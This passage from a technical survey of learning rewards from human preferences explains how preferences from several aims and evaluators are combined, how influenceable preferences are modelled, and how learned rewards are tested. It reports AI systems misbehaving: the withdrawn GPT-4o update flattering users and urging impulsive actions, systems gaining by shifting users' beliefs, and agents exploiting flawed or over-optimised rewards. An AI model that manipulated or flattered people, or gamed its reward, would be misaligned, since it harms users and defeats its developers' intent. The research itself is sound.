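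Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that the preferences for each aim, and for the combination, satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that today's preferences about tomorrow match tomorrow's preferences. He also assumes that if two plans are equally good by every aim, they are equally good by the combination. These assumptions can't all hold for a reward over transitions if the aims may have different discount factors. The proof uses pairs of plans that are equally good by one aim but not by the other. For such a pair, the combination has to use the discount factor of the aim by which the plans differ. Since such pairs exist for both aims, the combination has to use both discount factors, which is possible only if they are equal.

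The solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the designer multiplies each aim's weight by its own discount factor. The weights of play and work start at 1:1, become 0.5:0.9 after one step, and reach about 1:357 after ten. On the first day, play earns 0.5 and work earns 0.3. On the second, play earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person works from then on, as planned. This adds only one number per aim to the state. When the discount factors are constant, as here, a count of the days is enough.

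In preference learning, comparisons collected at one point in a task may therefore give the wrong trade-off between aims at another point. For example, a pilot's answers about the first minute could show speed and smoothness as equally important, even though the pilot plans to give nearly all the weight to smoothness ten minutes later.

### What pooled answers add up to

One person with several aims combines them before answering, but when researchers pool answers that follow different standards, the fitting algorithm combines the standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the algorithm's input, such as the evaluator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the evaluator received.

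They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of winning against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited answers, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score.

Suppose 55% of answers rank three flights in the order A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A then beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 55%, so its win rates add up to 1.10. B beats A in 45% and C in 100%, for a total of 1.45. C beats A in 45% and never beats B, for a total of 0.45. The fitted reward therefore puts B first, although A wins a majority of comparisons against each of the other two.

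The fit gets there by misreporting every pair. It settles where each flight's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed ones, and a single score per flight can't match the rates one by one:

| Pair | Observed | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The result also depends on which pairs the researcher asks about and how often. If C is left out, A beats B by 55 to 45 and comes first. A also comes first if all three flights stay in but the researcher asks about A and B more than four and a half times as often as about either of the other two pairs.

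The 55% in the calculation could be 55 pilots out of 100, or one pilot who is in a hurry on 55% of days. The data would be the same, but the right response would differ. If the single pilot is in a hurry because there is a patient on board, the state should include the patient, so that one reward can give different answers with and without a patient. If the pilot is just impatient, they may prefer to have the impatience ignored. With 100 pilots, recording who gave each answer would separate the two standards, but a single aircraft that serves all of them still has to fly one way.

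B isn't obviously the wrong choice, since every pilot ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. Whether that makes B better depends on how strongly the pilots feel, which these answers don't measure. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. If information about a grant for poorer students is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying, its average value is 1.2 points, but 80% of the answers go against it. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone when context is hidden. A Bradley–Terry fit does rank options by average value if the hidden context acts like noise that is the same for every option, but that condition isn't met when a grant matters a great deal to a few people.

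Borda counts also reward dishonest answers. If the 55% in the example pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls to 0.90 and C's rises to 1.00, so A comes first with 1.10. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that any method of fitting preferences amounts to a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers meant to choose one. The paper also cites a caution from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig about the comparison with voting. An election has a short list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of replies, and that range changes during training.

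Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their ideas on a public set of comparisons between chatbot replies. For half of the data, evaluators had picked the more helpful reply, and for the other half the less harmful one. The researchers fitted rewards to each half and to the whole. They checked how often each reward scored a harmful reply above a safe one on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. They also checked how often each reward gave the higher score to whichever of two ordinary replies people had judged more helpful.

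| Reward fitted to | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness answers | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness answers | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, as one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, as a range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row uses their own method, which gives each reply a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. A reply that is both very helpful and very harmful gets a wide spread, so judging replies by the low end of their spreads penalizes it. The spreads also help to detect hidden context. In one version of the method, the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two together. The tests covered only reward functions, not chatbots trained on them. A low percentage shows that something is missing from the input, but the researcher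 still has to find out what.

### Keeping the aims apart

Recent methods try to learn several rewards in the first place. They differ mainly in what they ask of the evaluator.

*LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that fits a separate reward to each teacher's comparisons. The agent then learns a set of policies, each with a different trade-off between the rewards, since usually no single policy is best on all of them. This avoids the Borda count, but it doesn't settle how to compare one teacher's points with another's. A Bradley–Terry fit produces larger reward differences for people who answer more consistently. If two pilots have equally strong but opposite preferences and one makes fewer mistakes in the comparisons, adding their fitted rewards favours that pilot's preferences.

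In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the evaluator receives each pair of segments with a set of weights on the objectives and says which segment is better under those weights. The same pair can get opposite answers under different weights without contradiction. The method fits one reward for each objective and trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change the weights later. But a pilot with a tacit sense of good handling may not know what it means to judge a flight with 70% of the weight on speed.

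In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) ask less of the evaluator, who sees two trajectories and says whether the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Christiano and colleagues discarded "incomparable" answers, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence that two aims conflict, which is one explanation of apparent incommensurability.

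Their model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities, much as Bradley–Terry does. Let the first flight be better by x in speed and by y in smoothness. With two aims, the scores are:

- first better: (x + y)/2
- second better: −(x + y)/2
- equal: a constant α
- incomparable: γ|x − y|/√2 + β, where β is another constant

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With α and γ set to 1 and β set to 0, the model gives an 84% chance of "first better" if the first flight is better by 3 on both aims. If it is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on smoothness, the chance of "incomparable" is 94%. The number γ controls how readily the evaluator answers "incomparable" when the aims conflict. For a flight that gains 9 in speed and loses only 1 in smoothness, the model still gives "incomparable" a 95% chance, which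 seems too high for most pilots. Halving γ lowers this to 37% and makes "first better" the most likely answer.

The main results are mathematical. One is that with two or more aims, no model that gives sensible predictions in the extreme cases has a convex penalty. A convex penalty has no false minimum where the fitting algorithm could get stuck. Roughly, "incomparable" has to be likely when the first flight is much faster and much rougher, and also when it is much slower and much smoother. A convex penalty for that answer would be low in both cases, so it would also be low halfway between them, where the flights are equal on both aims. The model would then predict "incomparable" where it should predict "equal". More answers bring the fitted model closer to the evaluator's true answer rates, but part of the guaranteed error bound remains however many answers are collected.

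The method also requires the number of aims to be known. Drago and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since an engineer can decide that speed and safety matter and tell the evaluator so. The requirement is harder to meet when the evaluator's standard is tacit. Finding the smallest number of aims that explains a set of answers is NP-hard.

### Whose reward counts when wants change

Separating standards helps least when one person holds them at different times and the system influences which one that person ends up with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for fast food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. If the assistant has learned to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that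 soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would then end up content in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

In Carroll and colleagues' formal model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. In their main example, Bob would at first rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has seen some, he becomes a believer and rates each further showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is positive by the third showing, so the system scores higher by turning him into a believer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have an objective much like this.

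They compare eight objectives. Five of them differ in which of the person's selves does the judging:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The present self, at each step | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The final self | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves of it afterwards |
| The initial self | The person's first wishes become fixed, even if they would have outgrown them |
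| The selves the person would have had without the system | The system can't help the person to develop further than they would have alone |
| Every self the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Fitting a reward once and then training on it for a long time resembles the third row. If Bob is a believer at the start, the system will keep him one and win him back if he changes his mind. Fitting the reward again later may not help, because by then he will give the same answers. Judging by the initial self also doesn't remove the incentive to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

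The remaining three objectives also have problems. A system that looks only one step ahead can still influence people, for instance through clickbait that pleases them now but disappoints them later. A system that must leave a person's wants exactly as they would have been without it may be able to do very little. A system that follows the person's correct self needs someone to specify which self is correct.

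Adding an item to the state repaired the landing example earlier, but adding the person's cognitive state here gives no reason to prefer one objective over another. The designer could use the enlarged state to write any of the objectives as a single reward function. One such function scores each step by the person's judgment at that time. This is the objective in the first row, and a system maximizing it would turn Bob into a believer.

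That reason can't be found in the numbers. Suppose a student pilot hates practising stalls and rates the first lesson at −100, but comes to value the practice and rates every later one at +100. Only the story differs from Bob's case, and most people would side with the student's later self. Carroll and colleagues say of their own example that changing the narrative can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. The judgement depends on how the person came to change, which comparisons of flights don't record.

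Pitis offers a compromise between the earlier and later selves of a person choosing between work and play. Following the first day's plan forever would give later selves no say, so at each step he keeps a share η of the weights inherited from the past and takes the rest from what the person wants now. In his example, the person's taste shifts over ten days from playing daily to playing occasionally. With η at 0, they play for five days and then once every ten days, a plan worth 2.635 to the first self. With η at 0.9, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 to the first self, only 3% less than its ideal of 3.2. This works well when tastes drift on their own, but if the system had caused the drift, the self it influenced would gain the same growing say.

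## Testing a learned reward and seeing how it fails

After choosing a state, a preference model and a way to combine answers, a researcher still has to check whether the fitted reward is any good. The easiest tests compare the reward with answers the evaluator has already given. Training an agent on the reward, or putting that agent in new conditions, takes more work but can reveal errors that those tests miss.

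### Predicting unseen answers

The usual first test is to hold out some of the evaluator's answers, fit the reward to the rest, and count how many of the held-out answers it predicts. The held-out answers should be about flights not used in the fitting, because otherwise a reward that works only on the flights it was fitted to could still pass.

How well a reward can predict an evaluator's answers depends on how often the evaluator gives the same answer when asked again. Suppose an evaluator repeats 82% of their earlier answers. If all the pairs are equally hard, the evaluator gives their more usual answer 90% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so no reward can be expected to predict more than 90% of the answers. If the evaluator instead always gives the same answer on 64% of pairs and tosses a coin on the rest, the limit is 82% (0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82). A reward that predicts 80% of the answers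 is close to the best possible in the second case. One that predicts 65% is missing part of what determines the answers in either case.

The choice of pairs also matters. Almost any reward function scores a clean landing above a crash, so high accuracy on such pairs doesn't show that it can rank flights a pilot would find hard to compare.

### Agreement over whole flights

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which measures how well a reward's ranking of whole trajectories agrees with a person's. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, calculate it from pairs as

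TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the evaluator rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only under the evaluator's ranking. The TAC is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Suppose an evaluator ranks ten pairs, and the reward ranks six the same way, two the opposite way and two as ties. The TAC is then 4/√(10 × 8), or about 0.45. When there are no ties, the TAC is twice the accuracy minus 1.

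Unlike several other measures, the TAC requires only the evaluator's preferences, not a known true reward. But it ignores how much returns differ, which matters when outcomes depend on chance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had true rewards and used the TAC to compare them with learned rewards on 500 trajectories per task. They chose the TAC over measuring the performance of trained agents because training was resource-intensive and because the TAC covers the whole ranking, not just the top-ranked behaviour. In one insulin-dosing task, a reward function that a language model wrote from a very detailed description had a TAC of 0.21, while a reward fitted to comparisons that a language model made from the same description had a TAC of 0.84.

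Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the TAC helps people design rewards. They used Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a craft between two flags on the moon. Its reward is a weighted sum of eight features, such as progress towards the pad, engine use and crashing. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips, and 11 reinforcement learning practitioners studied 15 of the pairs and adjusted the weights to match that researcher's preferences. All of them saw the return for each clip, but only some saw the TAC. Agents trained on rewards from the group that saw the TAC landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but with so few participants its size is very uncertain. The practitioners who saw the TAC also reported a lower workload, although they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

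The researchers then had an algorithm choose the weights by maximising a smooth version of the TAC, called Soft-TAC. It is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G(A) − G(B)))

where y is 1 if the evaluator prefers A and −1 if the evaluator prefers B, and α controls how quickly the function levels off. The usual Bradley–Terry penalty keeps growing as a prediction gets worse, so a few answers that the reward can't fit can have a large influence. Under Soft-TAC, their influence fades.

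With all 148 comparisons, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the usual penalty. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.63, five runs per method). Agents trained on the simulation's default reward always landed on the pad. The default reward uses the same eight features, so a weighted sum of them is enough for this task, and the learned rewards' shortfall must come from the answers or the fitting.

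The other test used the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. To train fast drivers, the researchers ranked laps by time to get 1,429 comparisons and fitted only the weight on progress along the track. Soft-TAC set this weight to about 7, and the usual penalty set it to about 0.5. The resulting agents averaged best laps of 270.0 and 277.5 seconds, respectively, compared with 275.7 seconds under the default weight of 1. With 118 comparisons of driving styles, Soft-TAC also produced more distinctly aggressive and timid drivers. The researchers trained agents with only three random seeds per method and ran no statistical tests, so it is too early to say that Soft-TAC is generally better. The speed test used an explicit standard, lap time, so it shows little about tacit understanding.

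### Comparing a sum with free scores

If a reward predicts fewer answers than the evaluator's consistency would allow, one can look for the reason by fitting the same answers without a reward function. Each flight gets its own free score, which doesn't have to be a sum of anything, and the scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula. Bewley and colleagues already do this as the first stage of fitting a reward tree, before they split the scores into rewards for transitions. Comparing the free scores with the sums gives a diagnosis:

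- If both predict the answers well, the answers give no reason to doubt that rewards add up.
- If only the free scores do, the evaluator has an ordering that a sum over this state doesn't express. Either the summing assumption or the choice of state is at fault.
- If neither does, although the evaluator answers consistently, the answers may contain cycles or mix several standards, or the preference model may be wrong.

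Free scores can't predict anything about a flight that the evaluator has never compared, so the test has to use unseen pairs whose flights each appear in other pairs.

The landing example has five decisive pairs, leaving out the tie between the two mixed approaches. Suppose the evaluator compares each of these pairs once and always answers according to their ranking. Let d be how much the fitted reward values a smooth step above a rough one. Smooth–smooth then beats rough–rough by 2d and each mixed approach by d, but rough–rough loses to each mixed approach by d. At temperature 1, the total penalty is smallest when

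σ(2d) + 2σ(d) = 2, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This gives a d of about 0.53. The table shows how likely the evaluator's actual answers are under this reward and under free scores of 4 for smooth–smooth, 2 for rough–rough and 0 for each mixed approach.

| The evaluator's answer | Pairs | Sum of rewards | Free scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth–smooth over rough–rough | 1 | 74% | 88% |
| Smooth–smooth over a mixed approach | 2 | 63% | 98% |
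| Rough–rough over a mixed approach | 2 | 37% | 88% |

The sum gets three of the five pairs right, for a TAC of 0.2, and the free scores get all five. Repeating every comparison a thousand times would still give a d of 0.53. Soft-TAC wouldn't help either. Its average for these pairs is tanh(2αd)/5, which keeps rising with d, so maximizing it would push the value of smooth steps as far above that of rough ones as the algorithm allows. In effect, this would treat the evaluator's two answers about rough–rough as mistakes.

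An agent trained on this reward flies correctly in calm air, but when turbulence forces a rough first step, it follows with a smooth one. The earlier reward of 1 for smooth and 0 for rough led to the same behavior, and storing the previous step would again fix the error.

One way the diagnosis can go wrong on real flights is that a sum of transition rewards may fit too easily. If every flight contains a transition that no other flight has, a large enough network can assign the flight's whole score to that transition and reproduce any ordering. To prevent this, a researcher could record two first halves that end in the same state and two second halves that start from it, then show the evaluator all four combinations. If the evaluator's preferences follow a sum of transition rewards, the evaluator should prefer the same second half after either first half, but the landing evaluator does not.

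A sum of step rewards may also fit the answers badly even when a suitable reward exists, because learning to score whole flights can be easier than learning to divide credit among their steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their method with two networks, one that scored transitions and one that scored whole trajectories. Their method needed far fewer comparisons than the first network, but its advantage over the second was smaller and less consistent. The answers in this test came from a built-in reward over transitions, so they did follow a sum. When free scores for whole flights fit better than sums, the gap is therefore stronger evidence against the sum if it remains after the researcher collects more answers and tries other networks.

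### Training an agent on the reward

Training can lead to behaviour the evaluator has never judged, so the next test is to train an agent on the reward, mix its flights with others, and ask the evaluator to compare them.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward can predict nearly all unseen answers and still fail this test. They used three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a program compared trajectories using a built-in reward. The researchers fitted networks to 52,326 comparisons, then tested the networks on comparisons between 60 new trajectories.

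| Task | Unseen answers predicted | Success with the learned reward | Success with the built-in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed had been slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and the spinning arm moved far faster than anything in those data. In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Almost all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon backwards also brings it closer to the mouth, so the network had learned to reward moving backwards instead of getting close.

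Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. To rule out poor training of the agents, they checked that each learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the behaviour of an agent trained on the built-in reward. With a human evaluator, one can similarly compare the learned reward's scores for the agent's bad flight and any flight the evaluator likes. If the bad flight scores higher, the reward is at fault, and if it scores lower, the agent probably needs better training.

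Errors in the answers made misidentification worse, often without lowering accuracy on unseen answers. One set of networks with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than networks that had less data and a validation accuracy of 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task.

A natural remedy is to show the evaluator the spinning arm, add the answers to the data and fit the reward again. Christiano and colleagues do this throughout training, which helps prevent failures like the endless volley in Pong.

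### Starting again with a new agent

Collecting comparisons during training can produce a reward that works only for the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the learned reward and using it to train new agents from scratch. A program answered the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model with a built-in reward.

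One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained while the reward was being learned, from one million to eight million steps, but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. Training the original agents longer improved them but made the new agents worse. With eight million steps, most of the clips being compared showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward therefore contained little information about how to get from bad running to good, which a new agent has to learn first.

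Another experiment had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. When a single network supplied the reward, some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents behaved much the same in both cases, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. They had rarely visited the outer room, where a single network sometimes gave high rewards by accident. Averaging five networks reduced these accidental rewards.

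The experiments used simple tasks, and the effect of longer training did not clearly appear in the small tasks with discrete states. A more recent paper, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), suggests that the problem can be reduced by using preferences to learn a correction to an existing reward. The corrected rewards mostly worked for new agents and for longer training, and longer training improved the results on a pandemic task. But the results sometimes depended heavily on the length of training used during the repair, so the paper recommends training new agents for that same number of steps.

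### Training for too long

An agent can improve at first and then get worse while its score on the learned reward keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human answers was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model as the evaluator. It compared pairs of replies and always chose the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then trained language models to score well on a proxy and tracked their gold scores.

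They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far either method had moved the replies away from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If d is now the square root of this divergence, the gold scores closely followed

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

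where α and β depend on the method, the proxy's size and the amount of data. For best-of-n, the score peaks when d is α/(2β). With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and falls to about 0.66 when n is 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to 60,000.

Fitting proxies to more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted little better than chance. Larger proxies also did better. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

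Simple random errors can't explain the decline in the gold score. Suppose each proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. Replies that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 2 points above the mean on the gold model. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but choosing replies with higher proxy scores still raises the average gold score. The noise must therefore have had a different distribution, or the proxy must have made systematic errors.

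Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Such a law would help a developer with a fixed set of answers decide when to stop training.

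### Changing the conditions

A reward can pass all these tests in the environment where the researcher fitted it but fail in another. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example in a small grid world where the agent earns 1 for covering a goal block. The researchers fitted a reward to the true reward values and then examined which parts of the image affected it. The fitted reward differed from the true rule, although both led to the same behaviour in training. The researchers argue that if the grid contained an object that destroyed goal blocks, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, which earns nothing under the true reward.

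A researcher can test for this by deliberately changing the conditions. For the landing, they could add turbulence, start the aircraft in unusual positions, and have the evaluator compare the agent's flights with alternatives from the same starting points. A flight that started with a rough first step would reveal the landing agent's error at once. The Gran Turismo study included a milder change. Its comparisons covered 19 cars, but the agents trained and raced with all 552, and the fitted weights still produced the intended driving styles. However, all the racing was on one track.

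### Wrong form or too few answers

Tien, McKinney and Gao and their colleagues all used a program or a model that answered according to a built-in reward. This reward was a sum over transitions in the robot tasks and, like the proxy, a score for each reply in the language-model experiments. So in most of these experiments a reward of the right form existed, and the learning algorithm failed to find it because it had too few answers, the wrong mix of clips or too small a network. These failures therefore aren't evidence that people lack a latent reward.

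Some of the tests by Tien and colleagues did involve missing information. In the feeding task, when the learned reward's input left out the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. When the input included the food, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The failure came from information missing from the state, as it did when the flight records left out the weather.

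The scratching task is harder to classify. The reward's inputs contained everything it needed, including what had happened one step earlier, but more data and a larger network didn't help. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. The reward already had the right form in principle, but the network didn't learn this rule without the added input. So a failure that persists after more answers are collected doesn't prove that no suitable reward exists.

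Collecting answers about the exact behaviour that went wrong is more informative. If the spinning arm came from too few answers, comparisons that include spinning clips should correct it without making the rest of the reward worse. If the reward has the wrong form, correcting one error tends to cause another. In the landing example, suppose the researcher notices the mistake in turbulence and asks for more comparisons of rough–rough with rough–smooth. Once this pair appears more than three times as often as each of the others, the fitted reward is higher for rough steps than for smooth ones. The agent then flies correctly after a rough first step, but it also flies rough–rough in calm air, where the evaluator would prefer smooth–smooth. No mix of these five comparisons makes the additive reward right in both conditions.

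### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known recent failure involving real users is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model gave responses aimed at pleasing users, which flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognised that this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

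OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, acknowledges that "a single default can't capture every preference" of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. This is the problem of several evaluators again, but it doesn't explain why the model became more flattering. OpenAI uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it attributes the flattery to focusing too much on short-term feedback in this update and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

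On this account, the feedback measured the wrong thing. Someone who gets encouragement for a bad plan may give a thumbs-up immediately and regret the plan a month later. Collecting more ratings right after the reply would not record that regret. Scoring each reply could still work, because an evaluator who considers the likely consequences could mark the encouraging reply down. To find out, a developer could ask users to judge whole conversations some weeks later and compare two models of those judgements. One model would add up a score for each reply, and the other would score each conversation as a whole, without requiring that score to be a sum of reply scores. If the sum predicts the later judgements as well as the whole-conversation scores do, the developer can keep scoring single replies but should fit those scores to the later judgements. If only the whole-conversation scores predict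 them, the score for a reply has to depend on more of the conversation, or the developer has to stop adding the scores up.

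## What to use when one reward function will not do

When a fitted reward keeps failing these tests, the best replacement depends on which assumption about the evaluator is false. A history-dependent reward may be enough if the evaluator has a settled ordering that depends on the past, but adding history won't help if there is no settled ordering. Some popular methods that seem to avoid using a reward still rely on most of the same assumptions, only less visibly.

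### Learning a policy straight from comparisons

Developers who train a language model on a fitted reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model produces reply y, and p(y) the probability after training. If r(y) is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty, the best trained model is

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

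where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged this to give the reward:

r(y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore adjust the language model until these differences predict the evaluator's answers, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning.

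Suppose β is 1, the original model produces replies A and B 40% of the time each, and the trained model produces A 60% of the time and B 20%. A's probability has grown by half and B's has halved, so A's has tripled relative to B's. This implies a 75% chance that the evaluator prefers A.

DPO still has a reward, which is the change in each reply's log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward can be written this way, apart from a constant for each prompt. DPO can't represent a cycle of preferences either, because it still gives each reply a single score. In their tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the usual method. It is a good choice when a single score per reply already fits people's preferences and the developer wants simpler training, but it doesn't fix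 a poor fit.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) does change one of the claims, because it assumes that people judge segments by regret instead of partial return. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for varying its actions. There, an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy takes it. The algorithm can therefore score a segment by adding up the log-probabilities of its actions, and adjust the policy until these scores predict people's answers.

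For example, suppose the policy gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the two in segment B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. With no discounting and a constant of proportionality of 1, segment A scores log 0.4 and segment B scores log 0.1, so the predicted chance that the evaluator prefers A is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

This also prevents the error that made an aircraft circle forever, in which every fitted advantage was too high by the same amount. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so the algorithm can't raise all of them together. Hejna and colleagues prove that the result is always the best policy for some reward function, however few answers there are, so the method still assumes a latent reward over transitions. DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action from the same state.

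On six simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program answering by regret, contrastive preference learning mostly matched or beat a method that fitted a reward first. When learning from images, it trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used about a quarter as many parameters. The results were more mixed with the human comparisons that Kim and colleagues had collected for the Preference Transformer:

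| Robot and data | Reward without memory | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, including expert data | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, data from a learning agent | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, including expert data | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, data from a learning agent | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers in the second row didn't follow regret, because one person gave them using rules planned in advance. Contrastive preference learning therefore makes most sense when clips stop partway through a task and evaluators know the task well enough to judge decisions. The designer also has to know how the evaluator discounts the future. If the agent will later work in a different environment, an explicit reward is more useful, because the best policy may change even when the reward doesn't.

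The label "reward-free" can be misleading. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, use it for a model that learns a new task from a few comparisons, without changing its parameters or ever seeing a reward. But they still assume that each task has a hidden objective, and in their experiments a hidden reward generates the comparisons. The experiments therefore show that a policy can learn from comparisons alone, but not that it can do so when no reward explains them.

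### Allowing cycles

A method that allows preference cycles has to predict each comparison from both options together. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a model that takes two replies and estimates the chance that a person prefers the first. With enough data, its estimate for one pair doesn't depend on how often the researcher asks about other pairs, whereas an estimate from a fitted reward function can.

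When preferences form a cycle, every option loses to some other option, so the agent needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the reply that people prefer. At the Nash equilibrium, neither policy can do better by changing alone. People prefer the equilibrium policy's replies to those of any other policy at least half the time.

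Suppose a pilot chooses manoeuvre A over B 60% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the agent flies each one. To break even against an opponent that always flies A, the agent's losses from flying B must equal its gains from flying C. B falls 10 points short of an even chance against A, and C exceeds it by 20, so

10b = 20c

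Against an opponent that always flies B, A gains 10 points and C loses 30, so

10a = 30c

The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 3:2:1, so the agent flies A half the time, B a third and C a sixth. This mix also breaks even against C, since 20a = 30b. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of each comparison puts B first, so an agent that maximises the fitted reward always flies B, which loses to A 60% of the time.

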